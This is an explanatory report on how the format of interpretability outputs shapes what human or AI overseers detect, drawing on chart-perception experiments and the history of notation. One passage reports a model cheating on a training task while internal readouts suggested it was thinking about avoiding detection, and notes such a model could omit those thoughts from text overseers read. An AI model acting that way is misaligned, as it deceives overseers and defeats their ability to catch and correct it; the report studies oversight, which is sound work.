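# How the presentation format of interpretability outputs shapes what overseers catch

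## What overseers see and how detection is measured

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its behaviour. A language model computes with long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them, so researchers build tools that turn some of those numbers into pictures, diagrams, statistics or prose. An *interpretability output* is what such a tool shows about how or why the model produced its behaviour. Its *format* is the way it presents information, as distinct from the information itself. An *overseer* is a person, or an AI agent acting for people, who reads these outputs to check a model for errors or deception. Overseers can act only on what they notice, and two overseers who receive the same information in different formats may notice different things. Testing whether they do requires care in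 establishing what information each one received and what counts as noticing.

### One fact, four displays

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model, with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might have done the same, or it might have memorised the pairing of Dallas with Austin, and its answer alone does not show which.

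The evidence lies in the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers that represent its internal state at each layer and each position in the text. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of reading them into decomposing the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. The parts are often *features*, directions or units in the activations that a researcher takes to stand for one concept, such as Texas. All this happens before anyone designs a display, so when an overseer misses something, the cause may be a bad decomposition rather than a bad display.

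*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the Dallas question to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and displays the result in several ways. The simplest is a *heatmap*, a colour overlay marking the parts of an input that an attribution method scores as important. This one colours the words that drove a group of neurons, blue for a positive contribution and red for a negative one. The score multiplies a word's input values by the rate at which the neurons' activity would change with them. A heatmap of the whole answer would show the relative weight of "Dallas" and "capital", but it would not show Texas, because that word does not occur in the question. The heatmap could therefore look the same whether the model reasoned through the state or had memorised the pairing.

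A *feature dashboard* is a page about one component: its label, the texts that activate it most, and related statistics such as which next words it makes more likely. Texas can appear on this page, but the page doesn't show how the component contributed to this particular answer or which other components it worked with. The label can also be tidier than the material behind it. One group of neurons in ADAG carries the label "Dallas Texas", while the machine-written description of what activates it lists "hard drinks" and "visited" beside Dallas as examples of locations. Arora and colleagues also found that, beyond the first three layers, the eight words or word fragments before a neuron fires do not explain its firing well. The short snippets on a dashboard may therefore leave out the cause.

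An *attribution graph* is a diagram whose nodes are features and whose arrows estimate how the features influenced each other and the output. In a graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a parallel shortcut. To make such a graph, researchers remove weak nodes and arrows, group the remaining features by hand, and hold the attention patterns (which move information between positions in the text) fixed. Error nodes, which nobody can interpret, stand for whatever the features fail to capture. The method gave the team satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a missing arrow is weak evidence that there was no influence. The arrows that remain are hypotheses, which researchers test by intervening on the model. When Arora and colleagues set the "Dallas Texas" neurons to zero in Llama, the probability of "Austin"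 fell from 96.5% to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

Finally, someone can summarize the analysis in a sentence, such as "the model placed Dallas in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas." This is easy to read and keeps the order of the steps, but it omits the shortcut, the strength of each path and the doubts about the method. Prose can also add claims that the analysis doesn't support. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) built a web tool that shows analyses of prompts such as "The capital of France is" as a heatmap and a circuit graph. Each comes with a narrative by a second model, which reads the image and a data summary. They split the narratives into claims and checked each against the data, which supported 181 of 204 claims about heatmaps and 297 of 308 about circuit graphs. The model that wrote the narratives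 also extracted the claims and judged some of them, so the true error rate may be higher. The check also doesn't measure *faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation reflects what drove the model's behaviour, because a narrative can accurately describe a misleading heatmap.

*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) divides reading a display into perceiving the marks, comprehending what they encode, and interpreting them as evidence about the model. Pale yellow marks on white are hard to perceive, and a decision tree with twenty nested branches is hard to comprehend. The reader's knowledge also matters. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the outputs of earlier tools, including attribution graphs, as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret with care.

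### What a comparison can isolate

Experiments in this area vary quite different things under similar titles, so if a team catches more faults with one tool than with another, the format may not be the reason.

A true comparison of formats uses *informationally equivalent* displays, meaning that everything in one can be inferred from the other. Labarta and colleagues came close to this. They showed 455 people heatmaps for an image classifier in three colour schemes and asked whether the classifier's prediction was right. Average accuracy was 51.4%, so close to guessing that an effect of colour would have been hard to detect. They report no significant difference between the colour schemes, but the p-values they print compare participants with and without visual impairments, not the schemes.

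Far more often, the method changes along with the format. The attribution graphs of Lindsey and colleagues show that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" are active on the line break before the line that will end in that word. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a plan for the same rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6 using a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), in which one model describes an activation in text and another rebuilds the activation from that text. If an overseer spots the plan sooner in the text than in the graph, the reason could be the prose, the method behind it or the different model under study. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), which asked people to work out what an artificial agent was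 trying to achieve, likewise compared explanation mechanisms that differ in content as well as appearance.

How much the method alone can matter is clear from Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, which looked for rhyme planning in small open models. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, six standard methods never once redirected the rhyme to a chosen word. Steering with features from a cross-layer transcoder, the kind of decomposition behind Anthropic's graphs, lifted the probability of one chosen word from practically zero to 0.457. An overseer holding the output of the six failed methods could not have found the plan in any format. (The plan also sat elsewhere: the line break that mattered in Claude had no causal effect in these models.)

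Other experiments compare showing an explanation with showing none. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who knew how to solve the problem were most accurate when they saw only the model's answer. For participants with some familiarity but little confidence, a summary of the model's reasoning was the most harmful type of explanation tested. These results can help designers decide whether to show an explanation and to whom, but not whether the same content would have worked better as a diagram.

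### Errors and deception

The faults that overseers look for also differ in kind. An *error* is a mistake that the display may help to expose. ADAG contains an example, which Arora and colleagues do not dwell on. Besides the Dallas question, they ran one whose correct answer is Atlanta, but Llama leans towards "Georgia", naming the state instead of its capital. When they switched off twenty groups of neurons, one group at a time, "Georgia" remained the most likely next word in nineteen cases. The exception was a group labelled "state name bias". Switching it off made "Atlanta" the most likely next word, at 43.6% against 34.0%. An overseer with that display can see that something is wrong and has a clue to where the fault lies.

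In *deception*, the displayed text may itself be written to mislead. The risk is most direct when the overseer relies on text written by the suspected model, such as a *reasoning trace* (the intermediate text a language model writes before its answer, also called a chain of thought) or a *written explanation* (prose that gives reasons for an output). Anthropic reports a case in which its model Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task while NLA text pointed to internal thoughts about how to avoid detection. A model in that position has a reason to leave such thoughts out of anything it expects an overseer to read.

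However, a false account does not prove that a model intended to deceive. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave 95 and, when asked how, described adding the ones and carrying the 1. The attribution graph instead shows one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to do arithmetic separately from learning to explain it, and that it learned to explain it by imitating explanations in its training data. Descriptions produced by interpretability tools can also contain false claims. An NLA description of the rabbit couplet mentions the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which the couplet does not contain. This is a *confabulation*, a specific claim in a machine-written description that is false or has no support. A reader can catch this one by looking at the couplet, but has no similar way to check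 an invented claim about the model's motives.

A format that helps overseers catch errors will not necessarily help them catch deception. Fluent prose can help a reader find an honest mistake faster, but it can also make a dishonest omission easier to miss. Measuring detection is harder too, because it requires knowing which cases are faulty. Experimenters get around this by planting faults, but the truth about real models is often impossible to establish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Claude privately believed it was being tested. They could not observe the belief, so they checked whether their measure rose and fell as inputs looked more or less like tests.

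### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Once the faulty cases are known, two proportions summarise an overseer's record. The *hit rate* is the share of faulty cases the overseer flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound cases the overseer flags. Some experiments also score *localisation*, which means identifying the step or part where the fault lies. In the Atlanta example, flagging the answer as wrong is a hit, and picking out the state-name neurons is localisation.

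False alarms deserve as much attention as hits, because a display can cause them. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) studied models that classify using a list of human-readable concepts, which the user can inspect. Mistakes in the displayed concepts appeared to lead people to reject correct predictions. The effect nearly disappeared when people could correct the concepts. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference was only just significant (p = .042).

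A high hit rate can come from good judgement or from flagging nearly everything. Signal detection theory separates the two. It treats the overseer as someone who receives a varying amount of evidence of a fault in each case and flags the case when the evidence passes a threshold. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false-alarm rate and *z* for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual estimators:

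$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

*Sensitivity*, d′, is the distance between the evidence from faulty cases and the evidence from sound cases, in units of their spread. An overseer with a d′ of zero is guessing. The *criterion*, c, is how suspicious the overseer must be before flagging a case. It is positive when the overseer is reluctant to flag and negative when the overseer flags readily. *Over-reliance*, accepting a model's output when it is wrong, can therefore come from a low d′, when the overseer can't detect the fault, or from a c that is too high, when the overseer could detect it but doesn't flag it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) treats over-reliance as a c that is too high, and adds that a test that scores only hits rewards suspicion. It also corrects for rates of exactly 0 or 1, which make *z* infinite, by adding half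 a case to the count and one to the total, so ten faults caught out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%.

Take two invented formats, A and B, and a stream of 10,000 cases of which 1 in 100 is faulty.

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 40% |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| c | 0 | −0.51 |
| Faulty cases flagged (of 100) | 80 | 90 |
| Sound cases flagged (of 9,900) | 1,980 | 3,960 |
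| Share of flags that are right | 3.9% | 2.2% |

Format B's readers catch more faults because they flag more readily, so hit rates alone would make B look better. But they are slightly worse than A's readers at telling faults from non-faults. The model behind the formulas predicts that if B's readers were strict enough to match A's 20% false-alarm rate, they would catch about 76% of the faults, compared with A's 80%. It also predicts that A's readers would catch about 92% at a 40% false-alarm rate.

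Under either format, nearly every flag is wrong because faults are rare. In an experiment where half the cases are faulty, 80% of the same readers' flags under format A would be correct. Experimenters often plant faults at similar rates to collect enough of them, so the share of correct flags in a laboratory is a poor guide to the share in actual use. Hit and false-alarm rates carry over better, provided people keep the same criterion for flagging when faults become rare.

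*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best criterion from how common faults are, from d′, and from how good or bad each outcome is. In the example, B's ten extra catches come with 1,980 extra false alarms, so at these settings B is the better choice only if missing one fault is worse than raising 198 false alarms. That may be true of sabotage in a model about to be released. If a reader of format A considered a miss and a false alarm equally bad, the best c would be about 2.7, and the reader would catch about 3% of the faults.

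### Why ratings do not measure detection

Asking people which display they prefer, or how far they trust the model, is much easier than planting faults, but it measures their opinions rather than their ability to detect faults. In Labarta and colleagues' heatmap experiment, participants reported 73% confidence on average, but their average recall (0.696) and specificity (0.332) give a d′ of about 0.08, which is close to no discrimination. Similarly, *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found that replacing bar charts with heatmaps made a system seem more predictable but did not improve people's predictions of what it would do.

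Trust is a flawed measure of detection because overseers who miss a fault have no reason to lower their rating. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people rated their trust in a model after reading chains of reasoning, some with planted errors. People who flagged an error reported markedly lower trust, while those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people did when the reasoning was sound. High average trust on faulty cases can therefore mean that people missed the faults, and a format that helps people catch faults might well score lower on trust.

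In *Perceived System Predictability*, people's ratings of trust and predictability helped predict which of them would answer correctly, contrary to earlier work by Hase and Bansal. But ratings that help identify which readers will be accurate can still mislead about which display works better, as the same study's comparison of heatmaps and bar charts shows. Comprehension quizzes come closer to measuring detection, if they are hard enough. The 18 computer science students who tried Eidt and Feldhus's tool rated its heatmap page clearly below its circuit page, yet even the novices averaged 95% on the multiple-choice questions. Scores that high leave almost no room for differences between formats to show, and none of the questions required anyone to find a fault.

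## The history and theory of notation

Mathematicians, physicists and programmers argued about which notations make work easier and reduce mistakes long before interpretability tools existed. *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (Larkin and Simon, 1987) gives the standard account of how two displays can hold the same information but differ in how useful they are to a reader.

### Same information, different work

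Larkin and Simon call two informationally equivalent displays *computationally equivalent* if the same inferences are quick and easy from both. How easy an inference is depends on the reader as well as the display, because the reader has to know how to find the relevant items, recognise them and draw the conclusion. A table of coordinates and a plotted curve can hold the same points, but people see a peak in the curve at once and have to search for it in the table.

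Their main example is a problem about pulleys. A weight, W1, hangs from the left end of a rope that runs over pulley A, and the right end helps hold up a second weight, W2. Pulley A itself hangs from another rope, which runs over pulley B, then under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley C carries the rest of W2. The task is to work out how heavy W2 is compared with W1 if nothing moves.

A rope pulls equally hard along its whole length, and pulls on the same object add up. If W1 weighs 1, the first rope pulls down on pulley A with a force of 1 on each side, so the second rope has to pull with a force of 2. That rope passes under pulley C and lifts it from both sides, with a total force of 4. W2 hangs from pulley C and from the first rope, so it weighs 4 + 1 = 5.

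Larkin and Simon wrote the problem out as a list of statements such as "W2 hangs from this rope" and calculated that a simple step-by-step reader would have to examine 138 items. They then indexed the same statements by location, as a drawing does. The reader made the same seven inferences, but could now move from each object to its neighbours and never had more than two places to look next. The few possible false starts failed at once.

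Much of the work of using the list is checking that something is absent. The first inference holds only if W1 hangs from no other rope, so the reader has to go through all 25 items. The last inference needs a similar check of 31 items. Together these two steps account for 56 of the 138. In the drawing, the reader only has to glance at the weight. Overseers often need to check for absence too, such as whether anything else influenced an answer, but they can do so at a glance only if the drawing is complete. The pulley diagram shows every rope, whereas researchers prune the weak arrows from an attribution graph.

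The 138 comes from a model of a reader, not from a person solving the problem. Larkin and Simon are also careful about the "sometimes" in their title, since a diagram may not put together what the reader will use together. Physics novices, for example, often draw a force that acts on one railway car in the diagram for the other. A diagram is also useful only to people who have learned to draw conclusions from it, which may be why some physics students refuse to make one. In a later review, *External Cognition*, Scaife and Rogers doubted that anyone clearly understood why graphics help when they do. More recent experiments with models' reasoning test whether a graph helps when it suits the task.

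### One multiplication in two numeral systems

Numerals are a convenient test of the theory because 106 and CVI stand for the same number. In *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems* (1993), Zhang and Norman asked which parts of a calculation people can read off the page and which they must supply from memory, a question they took further in *A Representational Analysis of Numeration Systems* (1995). They split the multiplication of two digits into five steps. For the 1 in 106 and the 1 in 18, the steps are to find their powers of ten (2 and 1), add the powers (3), find the values of the digits (1 and 1), multiply those values (1), and attach the power to the product (1,000).

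Hindu-Arabic numerals show the power of ten by position, so the first, second and fifth steps can be read off the page. The other two rely on memory, because the shape of an 8 doesn't show its value and people learn the times table by heart. (One sentence in the paper lists the fourth step as external instead of the fifth, which must be a slip, given the paper's own rule.) Ancient Greek numerals had separate letters for 3, 30 and 300, so all five steps relied on memory.

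Zhang and Norman do not make this count for Roman numerals. Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling Ancient and Modern Arithmetic Practices*, showed that Roman numerals can handle the basic operations, and Lengnink and Schlimm (2010), in *Learning and understanding numeral systems*, use Schlimm and Neth's method to multiply 106 by 18. They multiply each symbol of CVI by each symbol of XVIII: C × X = M, V × X = L, V × V = XXV, and so on. The fifteen products, pooled in any order, make MDCCCLXXXVVVVVIII. They then regroup the symbols, so that five Vs become XXV, the resulting five Xs become L, and two Ls become C. The result is MDCCCCVIII, or 1,908 (they write 900 as DCCCC because subtractive forms such as CM became standard only later).

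In Hindu-Arabic numerals the calculation takes six products. Eight sixes are 48, so write 8 and carry 4. Eight times 0, plus the 4, is 4, and eight times 1 is 8, which gives 848. The second line is 106 moved one place to the left, or 1,060, and the two lines add up to 1,908. Extending Zhang and Norman's question to both methods gives roughly this division of labour:

| | Hindu-Arabic | Roman |
|---|---|---|
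| Size of the unit (ones, tens, hundreds) | On paper, as position | In memory, from the symbol's shape |
| Number of units | In memory, from the digit's shape | Mostly on paper, as repeated symbols |
| Single-symbol products | 6, from a large memorised table | 15, from a smaller table |
| Where a product goes | In one particular column | Anywhere |
| Regrouping | Carried digits, remembered or jotted down | Swapping symbols on paper |

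Each system therefore has its own weak points. Lengnink and Schlimm review the systematic mistakes children make when learning the Hindu-Arabic methods, most of them collected by Robert Ashlock, who wrote a textbook on error patterns. One pupil multiplying 56 by 32 found the partial products 112 and 168, forgot to shift the second, and got 280 instead of 1,792. Ashlock attributed 67% of errors to carrying. Lengnink and Schlimm argue that most of these mistakes would not arise with Roman numerals, which have no zeros or carried digits and don't require columns, though they knew of no experiment that had tested this. But Roman numerals are longer, so there are more symbols to miscount or lose.

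Experiments with invented numerals support part of the argument. Weiers, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Learning Number Notations*, showed 204 adults the first twelve numbers of an unfamiliar system, in order and without explaining the rules. Half saw a Roman-style system and half a place-value one. Asked which of two new numerals was larger, the Roman-style group was right 85.3% of the time and the place-value group 75.9%. In both groups, accuracy tended to fall as the number of symbols on the screen rose. In an earlier experiment, Krajcsi and Szabó explained the rules to their participants and found a similar advantage for the Roman-style system in comparing and adding numbers. Neither experiment included multiplication, where the length of Roman numerals matters most.

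### Calculus and Feynman diagrams

Calculus is the best-known case in which people have credited a notation with the fortunes of a whole field. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed it independently in the late seventeenth century. Newton wrote a rate of change with a dot, as $\dot{y}$, and Leibniz wrote it as dy/dx. The dot leaves the reader to remember what *y* is changing against. Leibniz's form names it, and also makes the rule for chained rates look like cancelling fractions:

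$$\frac{dy}{dx} = \frac{dy}{du}\cdot\frac{du}{dx}$$

Most British mathematicians kept Newton's dots through the eighteenth century, while their colleagues on the Continent used Leibniz's symbols. In 1812 a group of Cambridge students that included Charles Babbage founded the Analytical Society to promote the Continental notation. According to the historian Niccolò Guicciardini's *The Development of Newtonian Calculus in Britain, 1700–1800* (1989), reform had begun earlier, in places such as the Scottish universities and the military schools. It is hard to tell how much the dots themselves held Britain back, as the traditional story claims, because people who adopted Leibniz's symbols usually adopted Continental textbooks, problems and methods as well.

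The fractions can also mislead. The modern notation for partial derivatives keeps Leibniz's layout, and for the pressure *P*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of a fixed amount of gas it gives

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial V}\cdot\frac{\partial V}{\partial T}\cdot\frac{\partial T}{\partial P} = -1$$

Cancelling gives +1, which has the wrong sign. Someone checking another person's work by eye could easily miss the error, because cancelling works for the chain rule and so the result looks right.

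Physicists adopted Feynman diagrams without agreeing on how to interpret them. Richard Feynman introduced the diagrams in 1948 for calculations about how light and charged particles interact. Each diagram stands for one of the many long terms that such a calculation adds up, and fixed rules translate its lines and junctions into mathematics. *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005), by the historian David Kaiser, traces how young physicists carried the diagrams from one department to another. Feynman thought of them as pictures of particles moving through space and time. Freeman Dyson, who derived the rules from quantum field theory, treated them more as a way to keep track of the terms. Geoffrey Chew and his colleagues at Berkeley later kept using the diagrams while rejecting the field theory from which Dyson had derived the rules. Kaiser also notes that the diagrams resembled photographs of particle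 tracks, which made it easier to take them for pictures of real events.

An overseer with an attribution graph could make a similar mistake, since an arrow looks the same whether the reader takes it for an observed cause or for an estimate that still needs testing.

A physicist can list the possible diagrams for a problem and notice that a term is missing, which is much harder in pages of algebra. The diagrams are less help in finding a term that was calculated incorrectly. In 1950 Robert Karplus and Norman Kroll published a correction to the magnetism of the electron, calculated with the diagrams. Some of their terms had the wrong values, and the mistake stood until 1957, when André Petermann and Charles Sommerfield separately reworked the problem.

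### Changing nothing but the spacing

In all these cases something else changed along with the notation. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, changed only the gaps between symbols. They showed undergraduates 240 equations and asked whether the two sides of each were necessarily equal, which makes the task close to looking for faults. Consider this one:

`a+b * c+d  =  a+c * b+d`

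The equation is correct because multiplication comes before addition and *b* times *c* equals *c* times *b*. But the spacing makes it tempting to add first, and then the two sides differ. Other equations had the same spacing but would be judged the same way whichever operation the reader did first. If odd spacing were merely distracting, it should have hurt performance on both kinds of equation.

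On equations where the order of operations mattered, the 44 students in the analysis were 38.7 percentage points more accurate when the spacing matched that order than when it conflicted with it. All but one of the students showed this effect. On equations where the order did not matter, the difference was 2 points. The students knew the rule, since the instructions had reminded them of it and they were told after every answer whether they had been right.

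With helpful spacing, accuracy on the equations where order mattered was 93.7%, so with misleading spacing it must have been about 55%, little better than guessing. Landy and Goldstone report that the effect of spacing did not depend on whether the equation was correct. This suggests that misleading spacing made the students worse at telling correct equations from incorrect ones, rather than just more or less suspicious. If accuracy was about the same on both kinds of equation, their sensitivity (d′) fell from roughly 3.1 to 0.25.

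Ovals around pairs of symbols had a similar effect, and so did the shapes of the terms, though more weakly. Of 30 students, 18 did better when similar-looking terms sat on either side of a multiplication sign, and 5 did worse. In another 2007 paper, Landy and Goldstone found that when people write formulas themselves, they usually leave less space around multiplication than around addition. This makes it sensible, most of the time, for readers to group symbols by eye.

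This is much better evidence about format than the history of calculus, because the displays contained the same information and the experimenters decided who saw which one. However, the spacing was exaggerated, with gaps of up to 12.7 mm beside gaps of 1.6 mm, and the equations were short, so the size of the effect may not carry over to displays designed with ordinary care.

### Hidden dependencies and error-proneness

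Thomas Green and Marian Petre (1996), in *Usability Analysis of Visual Programming Environments*, gave software designers, who can't run an experiment on every choice of layout, a vocabulary for discussing notations called cognitive dimensions. One of these is *hidden dependencies*, links between parts of a notation that a reader can't fully see. Suppose a spreadsheet cell contains the formula `=B2*F1`, where F1 is a tax rate. Anyone who opens the formula can see that it uses F1, but F1 itself shows only a number, not which cells depend on it. If a colleague has typed over that number, a reviewer could examine F1 closely and still not know which other cells are affected.

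*Error-proneness* is the degree to which a notation invites slips. A simplified version of a real fault in Apple's software shows how this can affect the reader as well as the writer:

```
if (first_check_fails)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if (signature_check_fails)
    goto fail;
```

The indentation makes the first two `goto fail` lines look as if they both depend on the first check. In the programming language C, an `if` without brackets controls only the next instruction, so the second `goto fail` runs even when the first check passes, and the program skips the signature check. Apple's code then reported success, because no check had yet failed. The fault weakened the security of web connections on iPhones and Macs until Apple fixed it in February 2014. Like the misleading gaps in Landy and Goldstone's equations, the indentation had no formal meaning but visually grouped the lines.

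Compulsory brackets would make this slip easier to see and programs longer. Arrows from F1 to every cell that uses it would show the dependency, but in a large spreadsheet they would make the numbers hard to read. Green and Petre expected such trade-offs. Their dimensions help a designer anticipate where readers will make mistakes, but not how often.

### Why survival is weak evidence

A notation's success does not prove that it helps people think, because nobody assigned notations at random. People used what their teachers, employers and trading partners used, and any of these could explain why one group did better than another. The historical record is also biased towards notations that succeeded. More than a hundred numeral systems have existed over the past five thousand years, and one of them now dominates the world, but trade and schooling could have spread it whether or not it prevented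 mistakes.

Little is known about how people calculated with Roman numerals. Weiers and colleagues cite the anthropologist Stephen Chrisomalis, who finds no direct evidence of how anyone used them for arithmetic. One writer in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, believes that the Romans calculated on an abacus and wrote down only the results. If so, comparing numeral systems by written multiplication tests Roman numerals on a task they were rarely used for. PIMS's *How did the Romans Calculate?*, a teaching page from a Canadian mathematics institute, suggests that Roman numerals may have lasted partly because they were harder to falsify, an advantage for anyone inspecting accounts. The counting board left inspectors no record of the intermediate steps, because moving the counters erased them.

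Most of this history concerns people doing their own calculations, and a format that suits them may not suit someone who has to check the result. Jsoftware's *Polynomials and Number Systems*, part of a mathematics primer, makes this complaint about ordinary long multiplication. Because each line mixes multiplying with carrying, a checker can hardly find an error without repeating the whole calculation, and may then repeat the error too. The primer's alternative is to write all the products in a table first. For 106 × 18:

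| | 1 | 0 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **× 1** | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| **× 8** | 8 | 0 | 48 |

The diagonals, from upper right to lower left, add up to 1 thousand, 8 hundreds, 6 tens and 48 ones, and carrying turns these into 1,908. A checker can now test each product separately and leave the carrying until last. Lengnink and Schlimm report that a related layout lowered the error rate in studies of pupils. The pupils were doing their own sums, so the studies don't show whether the layout helps people find someone else's mistakes.

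Someone who finds a discrepancy can still choose the wrong answer. Lengnink and Schlimm retell an interview with a boy called Malte, who subtracted 698 from 701 in columns and got 197. When the interviewer asked for another method, he counted up from 698 and got 3. Asked which answer was correct, Malte chose 197 because he had calculated it, whereas the 3 had come only from thinking.

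## Laboratory experiments on reading charts, colour maps and network diagrams

Landy and Goldstone's experiments on spacing are among many in which researchers change how a display looks and count readers' mistakes. Most use ordinary charts, maps and diagrams, but interpretability tools use the same bars, colours and arrows in their outputs. Charts also suit research on detection because the experimenter knows the right answer to every question.

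### Which marks people read accurately

Statisticians were already arguing about bar charts and pie charts in the 1920s. To put such arguments on a firmer footing, Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, broke graph reading down into ten basic visual judgements. They ranked these by how accurately they expected people to make them:

1. Position along a common scale
2. Position along separate, identical scales
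3. Length, direction and angle
4. Area
5. Volume and curvature
6. Shading and colour saturation

They left out hue, such as red as opposed to green, because hues have no single obvious order from small to large.

To test part of the ranking, they gave people 50 bar charts each and analysed the answers of 51 of them. Two bars or segments in each chart carried a dot. People had to say which was smaller and estimate, at a glance, what percentage it was of the larger. In some charts the marked bars stood on the same baseline, so people could compare the positions of their tops. In others the marked pieces sat at different heights in stacked bars, which forced people to compare lengths. A separate experiment compared pie charts with bar charts. The measure of error was

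$$\log_2\left(|\text{judged percentage} - \text{true percentage}| + \tfrac{1}{8}\right)$$

Each one-point increase on this scale means the error has roughly doubled. If the true answer is 50%, an estimate of 55% scores 2.4 and an estimate of 60% scores 3.3. The 1/8 stops very small errors from distorting the scale, since the logarithm of zero is undefined.

People judged positions clearly more accurately than lengths or pie slices. Converted back into percentage points, a typical error was 2.5 to 3.5 for positions and 5 to 6.5 for lengths. In the other experiment, it was about 2 for bars and 4 for pie slices. The gap was wider for large errors, with 2% of position judgements and 10% of length judgements off by more than about 16 points. People also made larger errors when the two bars were further apart, even on the same baseline, which is a reason not to put related numbers at opposite ends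 of a dashboard. People with technical jobs did no better than those without.

Later work supports most of this. In Cleveland and McGill's follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, position again ranked first, followed by length, then angle and slope, with area last. Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the bar-chart experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They could not control people's screens or lighting, yet position again beat length. Angle did no worse than length, contrary to what theory suggested. Quadri and Rosen (2019), in *You Can't Publish Replication Studies (and How to Anyways)*, surveyed papers that had repeated parts of the original work and found none that ran exactly the same experiment. The support therefore comes from variations on it, which is some reassurance that the result does not depend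 on one set of charts.

### When a heatmap's colours matter

Heatmaps show quantity as colour, which is at the bottom of Cleveland and McGill's ranking. Their experiments tested only position, length and angle, and they ranked the other judgements, including colour, by reasoning and from earlier research on perception. Heer and Bostock did not test colour as a code for quantity either. The low rank of heatmaps is therefore a well-motivated prediction, and neither paper measured how much less accurately people read quantities from colour.

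Cleveland and McGill illustrate the problem with a map of 1978 murder rates in the United States, on which darker shading means a higher rate. Texas dominates and Rhode Island is hard to see, because a large state has more shaded area than a small one with the same rate. New England looks like a tight cluster and the Deep South does not, although their rates span similar ranges (2.7 and 3.2 murders per 100,000 people), apparently because readers can tell dark shades apart more easily than light ones. Text heatmaps have the same problem with size, because a long word gets more colour than a short one with the same score.

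How much this matters depends on the overseer's question. Suppose a heatmap of a medical scan has a bright patch over the hospital's label in the corner. The overseer only has to notice that the patch is in the wrong place, and a strong colour on a pale background is easy to notice. Whether the score there is 0.7 or 0.8 doesn't matter. But if the Dallas heatmap gives "Dallas" a score of 0.6 and "capital" a score of 0.4, the overseer may want to know whether the model relied on the city much more than on the word "capital". Two bars on a common baseline would show the ratio at once, but two shades of blue show little more than which is darker. The overseer can misjudge even that, because a patch looks lighter against dark neighbours than against pale ones. Using blue for one sign and red for the other is less of a problem, since the overseer only has to tell two categories apart.

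Bars cannot simply replace the colours in a heatmap, though, because position already shows where in the picture or sentence each score belongs. Cleveland and McGill solved this for the murder map by drawing a small framed bar, like a thermometer, on each state. That works for 48 states or a dozen words, but not for the thousands of pixels in an image. For a short text, a designer can keep the colours to help readers find the important words and print the scores so that readers can compare them.

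Poor choices can also hide something that is plainly in the data. An eighteenth-century chart by William Playfair plots England's imports from and exports to the East Indies as two curves. The gap between them rises and falls sharply around 1760, but hardly anyone would notice, because viewers judge the shortest distance between two curves instead of the vertical distance. When Cleveland and McGill plotted the difference as a single curve, the peak was obvious. An overseer comparing a model's scores before and after training could miss a change in the same way.

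### Colour scales and artery diagrams

Borkin, Gajos and colleagues (2011) ran an experiment much closer to oversight in *Evaluation of Artery Visualizations for Heart Disease Diagnosis*, because participants had to find trouble spots. Dangerous deposits tend to form where blood exerts little friction on the artery wall. Doctors can't measure this friction directly throughout the heart's arteries, so researchers simulate the blood flow and colour a picture of the arteries to show the simulated friction. Borkin and colleagues asked 21 Harvard medical students to mark every region of low friction. Each student used both rotatable three-dimensional models and flat diagrams that laid out the branches side by side. Some students saw a rainbow scale and others a scale running from red through white to black.

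On average the students found 77% of the regions in the flat diagrams and 56% in the 3D models. Compared with the rainbow, the red-to-black scale raised the number found by about 47% in the flat diagrams and 82% in 3D. Harvard Gazette's *A better view of heart disease* (2011) gives the rates for the worst and best combinations as 39% and 91%, from which the other two follow approximately:

| Share of low-friction regions found | Rainbow scale | Red-to-black scale |
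|---|---|---|
| 3D model | 39% | about 71% |
| Flat diagram | about 62% | 91% |

The participants were students at a laptop, looking for a warning sign of disease rather than diagnosing patients, although the Gazette describes this as an improvement in a clinical setting. Still, the differences are very large, and they don't come from a greater readiness to mark regions, since all the students together marked only six wrongly. Students did worse on arteries with more branches when they used the 3D models, but the extra branches made no significant difference with the flat diagrams.

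The comparison of colour scales is better controlled than the comparison of the flat diagram with the 3D model, because both scales showed the same data. The flat diagram omits some of the arteries' shape, and the 3D model hides the back until the reader turns it.

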